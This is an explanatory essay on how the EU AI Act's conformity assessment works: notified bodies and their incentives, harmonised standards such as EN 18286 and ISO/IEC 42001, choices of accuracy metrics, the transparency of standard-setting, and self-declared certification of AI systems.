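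The certificate's conditions are worth reading carefully because they can show where a test result stops applying. The system's rate of one false alarm per thousand visitors might come from a test with 500 photographs on the banned list. The software compares each visitor's face with every photograph, so the risk of a false match grows roughly in proportion to the list's length. With 5,000 photographs, it would wrongly flag about one visitor in a hundred, or 500 people on a match day. A condition limiting the list to 500 photographs would make that limit clear to the stadium. Without it, the club could expand the list tenfold and still cite the certificate.

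If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is the problem, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate is valid for at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five years for products under Annex I. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment, with the same limit on each extension. If the company plans a change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, the body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.

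In the meantime, the body carries out surveillance. It must audit the company periodically to make sure that it still applies its quality management system, and it may run further tests on certified systems. Annex VII sets no frequency for these audits. The body has a right of access to the premises where the company designs, develops and tests its systems, but the procedure does not require an auditor to visit the stadium. If stewards have started to detain everyone the system flags, an auditor at the company's office may not find out.

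When a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body's response must be proportionate, it must give reasons, and the company can appeal. Companies that discover a risk in a certified system must inform the notified body as well as the authorities, so the body depends partly on the company for information that could lead it to withdraw the certificate.

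An authority can also withdraw a body's designation. The body's certificates then normally stay valid for nine months, but only if the authorities confirm that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

Certification companies also sell certificates outside this procedure. TÜV SÜD, a large German testing company, offers a voluntary certificate confirming that a product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements, so a buyer would need to know which ones, if any, the assessors left out. TÜV SÜD says the certificate does not replace the declaration of conformity or entitle a manufacturer to affix the CE marking. It may still help a company find gaps early.

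### How far an assessor has to look

The best-known European case on the duties of notified bodies involved breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel, but filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. French authorities discovered this in 2010. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had audited PIP's quality system for years, announcing its visits in advance.

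Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown the auditors that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held (C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical device rules of the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, and that national law determines when a negligent one must compensate them.

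National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, the Cour de cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour in October 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal held the company liable for negligence in May 2021. One issue in France was whether the auditors should have noticed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it.

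A notified body auditing the stadium company could face a similar situation if an auditor found an invoice for two million photographs from a data broker not mentioned in the technical documentation. The Court was interpreting an older law on medical devices, but its reasoning suggests that the body would have to ask what the company did with the photographs and, if necessary, examine the training data. If nobody found the invoice, it would be much less clear that the body had done anything wrong.

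After the PIP breast implant scandal, EU lawmakers required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act has no such rule, although software is easier to swap than the silicone in an implant. A company could submit one version for assessment and install another at a customer's site. To detect this, an assessor would have to compare the installed software with the certified version, which Annex VII allows but does not require.

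The AI Act is stricter about testing, however, than the rules the Court was interpreting. A notified body must carry out its own tests when the provider's do not satisfy it, so it would find it harder to argue that testing was never part of its job. But this duty starts only when the body has doubts, and misleading test results might not raise any if they are well presented.

### Too few assessors

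It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. In its 2025 position paper, Team-NB warned that some countries were slow to pass the laws they needed to designate bodies, and that this would lead to a shortage. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* in October that Team-NB thought a lack of assessors could hinder the Act. After the Council and Parliament agreed on the amendments in 2026, Team-NB estimated that designation procedures might start only in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess all the medical devices that contain high-risk AI. Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the end of that period.

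A body that a member state has already notified under a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, may temporarily assess AI in products covered by that law if the authorities have checked its independence and competence against certain requirements of the AI Act. It must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows, it can submit a single application for both designations. One AI Act designation covers all the Section A laws for which the body is designated.

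According to the recitals, the temporary power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about six months before the requirements for these products take effect on 2 August 2028. The operative text, however, sets only the deadline for applying. The European Parliament and Council did not make clear whether a body with an application pending in spring 2028 may continue to assess AI.

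The stadium company has a more immediate problem, because the temporary rule does not cover biometric systems. If the standards for its system are still incomplete in December 2027 and no member state has designated a body for remote biometric identification, the company cannot lawfully put a new system on the market. DEKRA's accreditation suggests that at least one organisation is preparing for this work, but companies could wait a long time if it is the only assessor.

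Notified bodies are fairly confident in their skills. Team-NB points out in a paper that its members have assessed AI in medical devices for years, and it expects the challenges of the new law to be mainly administrative and legal. That seems too optimistic. In the same paper, Team-NB asks for guidance on how manufacturers should account for privacy, non-discrimination and human dignity, and notes that the terms "AI system" and "safety component" need clarification. A body may be excellent at testing whether software misses tumours but have little experience in judging whether lower accuracy for one ethnic group amounts to discrimination. It would need different experts for that, and possibly different data.

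### Who pays the assessor

The provider chooses and pays the notified body, so critics object that the body has a commercial reason to be lenient, even without a bribe. The body can expect further income from surveillance audits, supplements, renewals and the company's other products if it certifies the stadium system, and may lose the customer if it refuses. When the requirement is an "appropriate" level of accuracy, an assessor who wants to keep a customer can accept a poor accuracy figure without saying anything false.

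The Act addresses part of this criticism. A notified body must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system being assessed. Its managers and assessors may not take part in developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It must also have liability insurance. Accreditors check its impartiality, and authorities can restrict or withdraw its designation. Defenders of this arrangement can also argue that a certifier's reputation suffers if its certificates prove worthless, and that public authorities lack the staff to do the work themselves.

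These rules are good at preventing an assessor from judging its own work, although the line between assessment and consultancy can be hard to draw. Besides its voluntary certificate, TÜV SÜD offers training and "gap assessments", which show where a company falls short of the Act. Listing the gaps is close to ordinary assessment, but advising the company on how to close them would be consultancy. If the same organisation later became the company's notified body, it could be examining documentation that its own staff had helped write.

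The rules do much less about a notified body's wish to keep a customer. The PIP case shows that accreditation-style controls and a valuable reputation do not guarantee a thorough audit. It does not prove that fees distort judgement, because TÜV Rheinland may have failed to discover the fraud for other reasons, including PIP's efforts to hide it. The shortage of notified bodies may reduce the commercial pressure for a while, because a company that has waited a year for an assessor cannot easily threaten to go elsewhere. The pressure would return as more bodies enter the market and compete for customers.

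The incentives are different for the small number of systems whose outside assessment the AI Office is responsible for. These include systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its corporate group, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Most AI in regulated products is excluded, so in practice this will mainly affect biometric systems. If the stadium company had built its face recognition on its own general-purpose model, it would apply to the Commission and not directly to a notified body.

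The company would still pay the notified body, but the body would act on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission could end the delegation immediately if the work was inadequate. The body would therefore have less reason to fear losing the company as a customer by being strict, and would risk losing the delegation if it was careless. One weakness remains, because the AI Office also enforces the Act for these systems after they are on sale. If it later found that the stadium system broke the rules, it might have to admit that an assessment carried out in its own name had missed the problem. Legislators could avoid this by having one authority appoint the assessor and another enforce the Act after sale, with providers still paying for the assessment.

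## What conformity with a standard shows

The AI Act sets no pass mark for accuracy and gives little detail about procedures, which creates a difficulty for both the maker of the ranking tool and the notified body examining the stadium system. Legislators left such details to technical standards, as they have in much EU product law since 1985. A company that follows a suitable European standard gains a legal presumption of conformity. Some standards contain very little about the product, although customers may take a company's claim to follow one as a sign that the product is good.

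### Authors and auditors

Standards organisations such as ISO do not certify anyone, but this is easy to miss because standards and certification often appear together. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an online shop's entry for the EU's new standard on quality management for AI, has a "Get Certified" section with sponsored listings for the certifiers BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV. The AI Act does not require providers to buy such a certificate. The presumption of conformity comes from following the standard, and a company can follow it and keep the evidence without hiring an outside auditor. A company that stops following the standard loses the presumption, even if it still has a certificate.

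### The route to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023 and replaced that request in 2025, after the Act had become law. It sent both requests to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. The Commission lists ten subjects for the standards: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies.

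Commission officials attend the meetings to explain the law and point out problems early. The European Commission put their number at seven in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials have no vote and do not draft the text.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which their national members vote and anyone interested can comment through those members. The committee revises the text, and the members normally hold a formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The published standard has no special effect under the AI Act yet.

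The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity takes effect. Member states and the European Parliament can still object that the standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

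In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. By October the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards could be available by the end of 2026.

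The package also allows a draft to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, and the committee then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version. Suppose an equality body comments that a draft on data lets providers overlook older applicants. If enough national members have approved the draft, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without fixing the problem, and providers would follow that version until a better one replaced it.

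As of October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published only the standard on quality management. The drafts include prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18285 on conformity assessment ("pr" marks a provisional text). The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications in place of the standards, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

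### How far the presumption reaches

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Normally an authority can require the software company to demonstrate that it meets the Act. If the company has followed a cited standard, the authority must instead show that the company does not comply. The Commission described this more loosely to the Ombudsman, writing that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". A company would be unwise to depend on that wording, because authorities can rebut the presumption.

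An authority could challenge the company in two ways. It could show that the company did not follow the standard, for example, because its procedures require someone to review complaints and nobody ever has. In that case the presumption never arose. Or it could accept that the company followed every clause and show that the result still falls short of the Act. That would be harder, since the authority would in effect be criticising a text the Commission had approved.

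The presumption also applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission wrote this limit into its 2025 request, and each cited standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the law. If the software company followed a standard on logging, the presumption would therefore cover its logs but not bias in its rankings.

According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), a provider may demonstrate compliance without using a harmonised standard, and it remains responsible for meeting the law whichever way it chooses. In practice, using another method is harder for a small company, which has to persuade an authority that the method is good enough, while its competitor can cite a standard. Makers of face recognition systems also need the standards if they want to avoid a notified body.

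### EN 18286, the first one finished

The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, is the first to have completed this route under the AI Act. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's explainer on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen partner or liaison organisations could also comment, including a trade union confederation and a network of equality bodies. CEN and CENELEC approved the text in June, according to their announcement, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

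Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider that relies on the standard should check the decision for restrictions, because the presumption of conformity covers only the parts of a standard that the Commission has cited.

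EN 18286 covers Article 17, the provider's duty to have a quality management system. It leaves Articles 9 to 15, the requirements for the AI system itself, to standards still in development, so it changes less for the ranking tool than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it declares that "This standard changes everything". Whether the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 is also open to dispute, because the Commission's 2025 request described the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The Commission evidently considers a presumption for Article 17 possible, since it has examined whether another standard could provide one. But a provider in court over its quality management might have to argue that the presumption applies.

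CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. It notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which includes customers' expectations. A tool for ranking job applicants could still be of excellent quality by the draft's definition if recruiters found it slow and irritating. The draft covers a system from its first design to its use by customers, including managers' responsibilities, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

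If the software company follows such a standard, it will have decided who approves a new version and which tests the version has to pass first. It will also have a procedure for handling an employer's complaint that the tool ranks older applicants too low. These arrangements make it more likely that someone will notice a fault and be responsible for correcting it. They do not show how version 3.2 ranks applicants, because the company could consistently apply a poor threshold.

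The draft does mention more direct evidence. A note on checking whether controls protect fundamental rights lists consulting people who may be affected, testing in real-world conditions and review by independent experts, but only as things that verification "can include". A separate annex on consultation is informative, which in a standard means that nobody has to follow it. A careful provider could learn a good deal about its tool by using the note and the annex, but a provider that skipped the consultation could still conform to the standard.

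EN 18286 also fits oddly with the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should concern products and not companies. A standard for Article 17 can hardly avoid regulating a company, because the article does. This is a reason to read "complies with the harmonised standard" carefully. For a toy, the phrase may mean that a small part stayed on when a tester pulled it, whereas for EN 18286 it means that the provider works in a certain way.

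### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, well before EN 18286. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and processes by which an organisation governs the AI it makes or uses. A bank that buys all its AI from others can be certified to the standard, just as a software company can.

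ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know about AI, to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A body that follows 42006 should be better at judging whether a company's AI risk assessment is serious. Neither the company nor its products become certified to 42006.

| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
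|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | Bodies that certify against 42001 |
| Aim | Meeting the AI Act's duties for providers | Governing AI in line with the organisation's policies and objectives | Competent and consistent audits |
| Presumption under the AI Act | For the quality management system | None | None |
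| What an assessor examines | The provider's procedures and records | The organisation's procedures and records | The certifier's staff and methods |

The Commission decided that 42001 could not satisfy Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it gave two reasons: the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they define "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO's management-system standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation assesses in light of its own objectives. For the software company, losing its largest customer is a risk in ISO's sense, but not one that the AI Act is meant to prevent. Harm to an applicant who is wrongly denied an interview matters under both, because 42001 also requires an assessment of how AI affects individuals and society. However,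 the company has more freedom under 42001 to decide how much that harm should count.

An organisation using 42001 also has more freedom in choosing its safeguards, because it compares its measures with a list of controls and can justify leaving some out. Smith notes that a harmonised standard may not allow the provider to make arbitrary choices, such as selecting from such a list.

The most informative line on a certificate against 42001 is the scope statement. The software company's might read "The AI management system for the development and support of recruitment software at the Munich office." This identifies an activity and a place but gives no version number, error rate or intended purpose, and the auditors did not need any of these to write it. They might have looked at the release records for version 3.2, but only as an example of how the company works.

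A certificate's scope can also be narrower than the company's advertising suggests. If the certificate covered only the company's customer-service chatbot, the company could still put "ISO 42001 certified" on its home page, directly above a picture of the ranking tool. The statement would be true of the company, but an employer who never asked for the certificate would probably think it covered the ranking tool.

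A 42001 certificate still has value. It means an independent auditor has looked at how the company manages AI, and no one outside the company does even that for a recruitment tool assessed under internal control. The company can also reuse the work for EN 18286, because the draft of that standard includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of 42001. An employer choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers could sensibly prefer the certified one, provided it then asks for test results.

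### Deciding what is accurate enough

The planned standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, should deal much more directly with how a system behaves, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will settle the hardest questions. In the AI Act, "accuracy" means roughly how well a system performs the task it was designed for, so a provider first has to decide how to measure that performance. The researchers identify four choices in this decision: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold for acceptance.

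Their main example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Because melanoma is very rare in the general population, a program that told everyone they were healthy could score about as well. The figure might be correct, but it would be useless to a patient.

The same thing can happen with the ranking tool. Suppose the company tests it on 1,000 past applications, of which recruiters judged 50 to be suitable. The tool places 45 of these in the top fifth, the 200 applications that the employer will read. The company can then report any of the following:

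- The tool found 90% of the suitable applicants.
- Only 22.5% of the applicants it placed in the top fifth were suitable.
- It sorted 84% of all applications correctly, counting the 45 suitable ones in the top fifth and the 795 unsuitable ones below it.

A program that put nobody forward would sort 95% of the applications correctly, because 950 of them were unsuitable. The company should therefore not use that metric alone. The choice between the other two depends on whether missing a good applicant is worse than wasting a recruiter's time.

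Balancing several metrics is harder. Suppose 20 of the suitable applicants are women and 30 are men. With its current settings, the tool finds 16 of the women and 29 of the men, or 80% and 97%. With alternative settings, it finds 17 women and 26 men, or 85% and 87%. The alternative settings give much more even rates but find fewer suitable people overall, 43 of the 50 rather than 45. If the company requires the tool to find at least 90% of all suitable applicants, the current settings pass and the alternative settings fail. If it instead requires the rates for women and men to be within five percentage points of each other, the results are reversed, even though both tests were done correctly.

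The data also involve a choice. Here, "suitable" means that recruiters judged the applicant suitable. If those recruiters disliked gaps in a CV, a tool that penalises gaps will score well. And if only two people who applied in Polish are suitable and both are in the top fifth, the company can report a 100% success rate for that group, although one miss would have halved it.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect prEN 18229-2 to tell providers how to select, measure and document metrics, but to leave the value judgements to them. European standards committees usually avoid such judgements, and experts do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The standard would then require good procedure more than good results. This may still be compatible with the Commission's wish for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices, since a standard can require a provider to report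 results for women and men separately and justify any gap, without setting a maximum gap.

There is a reasonable case for stopping there. An accuracy threshold that suits a tool for shortlisting warehouse workers may be far too lax for one that reads medical scans, and a committee that set a threshold in 2026 might have to defend it long after better systems were available. The Act also requires providers to list their metrics in the technical documentation, explain why these are appropriate, and give the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups, so an authority can see which choices the provider made.

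The weakness is that the company benefits from a favourable result and, with a little experimentation, can find a respectable metric on which its product does well. The Act's rules on risk management require the company to set thresholds before testing, but this helps only if it has not already seen similar results from the previous version. More specific standards would leave the company fewer such choices. CEN and CENELEC are working on two technical reports on accuracy in image recognition and language tasks, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not expect standards of this kind to settle the value judgements either.

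### Private committees and public rights

If a committee did set a limit on the gap between women and men, an unelected body would be deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being made. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and summarised the group's concerns: the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent, the minutes were not public, and large technology companies had too much influence.

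The campaigners relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The campaigners concluded that the drafting of these standards should also be open, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

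The European Commission (2025) had already answered some of this in a letter to the campaigners. It accepted that bringing fundamental rights into a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge", but said that its request for standards had stressed inclusiveness and that far more experts on fundamental rights were taking part than in work for other product laws.

In its longer reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defended the current arrangement. It argued that standardisation is a private activity and that the Commission's job is to check that the result meets the law. It said a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the Court's ruling on access does not apply to drafts or minutes. It also argued that conflict-of-interest rules like those for expert groups would exclude AI providers, who have much of the technical knowledge. As evidence that other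 groups have influence too, the Commission noted that an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that a trade union representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness.

There is little evidence either for or against the campaigners' claim that large companies dominate the committee. The Commission cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This figure counts people rather than hours spent drafting, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission holds no official statistics. Its officials can see which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person.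 Perhaps the best argument for CEN and CENELEC to publish experts' employers and clients is that outsiders could then check the campaigners' claim.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she also suggested several ways to encourage those bodies to be more open, which she publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

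Her finding counters the charge that the Commission neglected its duties, but it does not settle whether private committees should make such decisions. The case against the committees also depends on who would decide instead. If JTC 21 avoids setting a limit for the ranking tool, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would expect, the software company will set its own, without a public enquiry or trade union involvement. The people most affected would have less influence over that decision than over the committee's. Legislators could set limits for a few sensitive uses, which would have more democratic authority but take longer to correct.

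*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for a scrutiny board to decide whether draft standards respect EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and for free access to the text of harmonised standards. The law already partly provides for this access. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and by its reasoning EN 18286 has been one of them since its reference appeared in the Official Journal.

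In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the whole standardisation system that would make it faster and give smaller companies more say, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A faster process might help consumer groups and trade unions, since length and cost are among the main obstacles to their taking part. But it would hurt them if the time were saved by shortening the enquiry or the formal vote, where they can still object to a finished draft.

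## Published documentation and self-declared certification

Most of what a provider writes to meet a standard or the AI Act stays inside the company. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish, which may include model descriptions, test results and sometimes code. Such a documentation release carries no attestation. It shows that a named party made certain claims on a certain date, in a form that others can check. Someone still has to find out whether the claims are true and whether the system meets any legal requirement.

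### Public documents and the technical file

AI developers mainly publish four kinds of document:

- A model card is a short, structured description of one trained model, with its intended uses, test results and limitations.
- A system card describes a model together with the safeguards and other components around it.
- A technical report explains, in the style of a scientific paper, how the developers built and tested a model.
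- A code repository holds a program's source files and their history, usually with an introductory page called a README. It may or may not include the trained weights, which are the numbers a model has learned and uses to produce its answers.

Developers don't follow these formats consistently. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed documents from five leading developers and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

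The AI Act requires providers to write a technical file that gives authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess the system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Some would also appear in a good system card, such as the system's intended purpose, version and architecture, the origin of its training data, and its accuracy for particular groups of people. Others are much more detailed than what a company would normally publish, including test logs, a detailed description of risk management, the plan for monitoring the system after sale, and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

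If the maker of the ranking tool tested version 3.2 six times, it could quote the best result on its website, but it must include all six reports in the technical file. Because the reports are signed, an authority also knows whom to question. Smaller companies may provide the same elements using a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

The company does not have to publish this file. *Article 78* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, including source code. A rejected applicant therefore cannot simply ask to read the file, but can look up the tool in the EU database. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider must enter the tool's purpose, a "basic and concise" description of its data and operating logic, a copy of the declaration of conformity,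 and the instructions for use. Because the instructions must include the expected accuracy and known limitations, the applicant could learn more from the database than from the company's website.

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires most of this database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Entries for police, migration and border-control systems are in a non-public section. The database also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient could not use it to look up software that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

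### What dates, identifiers and reviewers add

Some developers support their publications with technical or scientific checks. A timestamp from an independent service shows that a file existed by a given time, which helps if a company later claims that it warned customers about a fault from the start. Dates in a code repository are weaker evidence because the person who saves a change can usually set its date.

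A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent reference that should lead to a document even after its web address changes. Some archives give one to anyone who uploads a file, so a DOI does not mean that anybody else has read the document.

A checksum is a short string of characters calculated from a file. With a modern method, changing a single letter in the file produces a different string. If the software company publishes a checksum for version 3.2, an employer can confirm that it received the same file. This does not help if the tool runs on the company's servers, because the employer never receives the file.

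Peer review comes closest to an assessment because independent experts examine the evidence before a journal publishes it. But reviewers usually judge the manuscript without running the system. They are also deciding whether the work deserves publication, so a paper that accurately reports that a hiring tool fails half the time could pass review.

These checks make it harder for an author to deny a claim or quietly change it later. None of them is an attestation of legal conformity, because nobody has compared the evidence with the legal requirements and decided that the system meets them.

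### A repository labelled "certified"

Suppose a small developer publishes a design for recruitment software. The release includes a twelve-page description of the architecture, a code repository, a DOI, a checksum and the date 3 March 2026. One module deletes each applicant's age, sex and nationality, and a language model then scores the rest. A green badge on the README reads "Certified for high-risk deployment". The maker of the ranking tool is considering the design for version 4.

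The table compares the release with what a reader needs to know from a certificate.

| Blank | What the release provides | Evidence that would fill the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Who attests | The developer's name, but no certifier | The name of an independent body, and a certificate number that the body confirms |
| Object and version | A design and a code release, without trained weights or settings | The exact code, weights and configuration that the body assessed |
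| Requirement | None; "high-risk" is a legal category | The articles or clauses applied, with thresholds |
| Evidence | The developer's own software tests | Test reports on realistic applications, with results for relevant groups and a reviewer's findings |
| Date | 3 March 2026, the date of publication | The date of the decision, and of its expiry or next review |
| Use | Any high-risk use | A stated purpose, with the intended users and conditions |

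The developer has not properly filled in any of the blanks. It gives its name and a date, but the date is that of publication. Even a conscientious assessment by the developer would support only a declaration. More evidence would not make the badge a certificate, because the AI Act provides none for recruitment tools.

The software tests have some value, since they might confirm that the module always deletes the field "date of birth". But they would also pass if the text still included the applicant's year of graduation, which the language model could use to estimate age. The term "high-risk deployment" covers everything from marking exams to checking asylum claims, and no single set of tests could support a claim about all of them. The developer could have written a narrower and more useful statement, such as "Release 1.0 passed our own tests for deleting personal fields. Nobody has assessed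 it under the AI Act."

If the software company adopts the design, it becomes the provider of version 4 and has to write the technical file, including how it used other people's tools. Suppliers must normally agree in writing to give a provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the 2026 amendments that this duty does not apply to components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The developer could therefore display its badge but refuse to answer the company's questions, leaving the company to produce the missing evidence itself.

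### An emotion-recognition system assessed by its makers

Self-assessment can be much more thorough than this. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's facial expression. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. This detailed questionnaire covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team assessed only reliability and fairness because it lacked time for other dimensions with a similar level of risk.

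The original software was no longer in development, so the team rebuilt its model from the public documentation. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy. Further testing showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% expected from a model with no preference among the four answers. The accuracy figures had not revealed this problem. Part of the cause may be that the original training method, unlike the team's new one, did not train the model to produce probabilities.

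The team also enlarged the model, added training images, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. The improved model was 68% accurate on test images, above the team's minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%. If 79% is an average over all the test images, the model had gone from underconfident to overconfident, because its confidence now exceeded its accuracy.

On fairness, the model was right for 70% of women and 66% of men, and the largest gap between racial groups was about eight percentage points. The team judged these differences acceptable. But accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The team could not find more training images of older people and argued that this group was not the installation's main audience. It would still have to fix the problem before certifying the system for other settings. The team concluded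 that the improved system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions.

The same people built the system, chose which dimensions to assess and decided which gaps were acceptable. An independent assessor might also have accepted those gaps for an art installation, but Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that a third party would have provided additional validation.

They name two gaps between their exercise and compliance with the AI Act. First, the harmonised standards were unfinished, so the system had no presumption of conformity. Second, the catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the assessment procedure the Act requires before a provider signs a declaration of conformity.

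The second gap is more fundamental, because a provider can comply without harmonised standards but cannot skip the procedure. The first gap also matters for this system, because emotion recognition is a biometric use. While the standards are incomplete, a company that wanted to sell the system for a high-risk use would need a notified body once the rules apply, even if it had completed the catalogue carefully.

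### How much developers publish

Outsiders often have less information than the RIOT team did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. The average score was about 41 points. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14.

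Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. They usually published test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model worked out the answers or had already seen the questions in training.

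The average had been 58 in 2024, but openness declined less than the drop suggests. According to the project's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and included some companies for the first time. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

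Mamirov and colleagues obtained very different results when they had language models search for public documentation on 50 AI models and rate how complete it was. Several large developers scored about 80%, including xAI, which shared last place in the other index. The two projects measure different things. Wan and colleagues devote 34 of their 100 indicators to data, computing power and other resources used in development, whereas Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the score to safety evaluations and critical risks. A company that quotes its transparency score should therefore explain what the score measures. Neither score shows that a system is safe, and the language models in Mamirov and colleagues' project checked whether information was present but not whether it was true.

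The Hugging Face sample suggests that readers learn more from model cards about how a model works than about how it might fail. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

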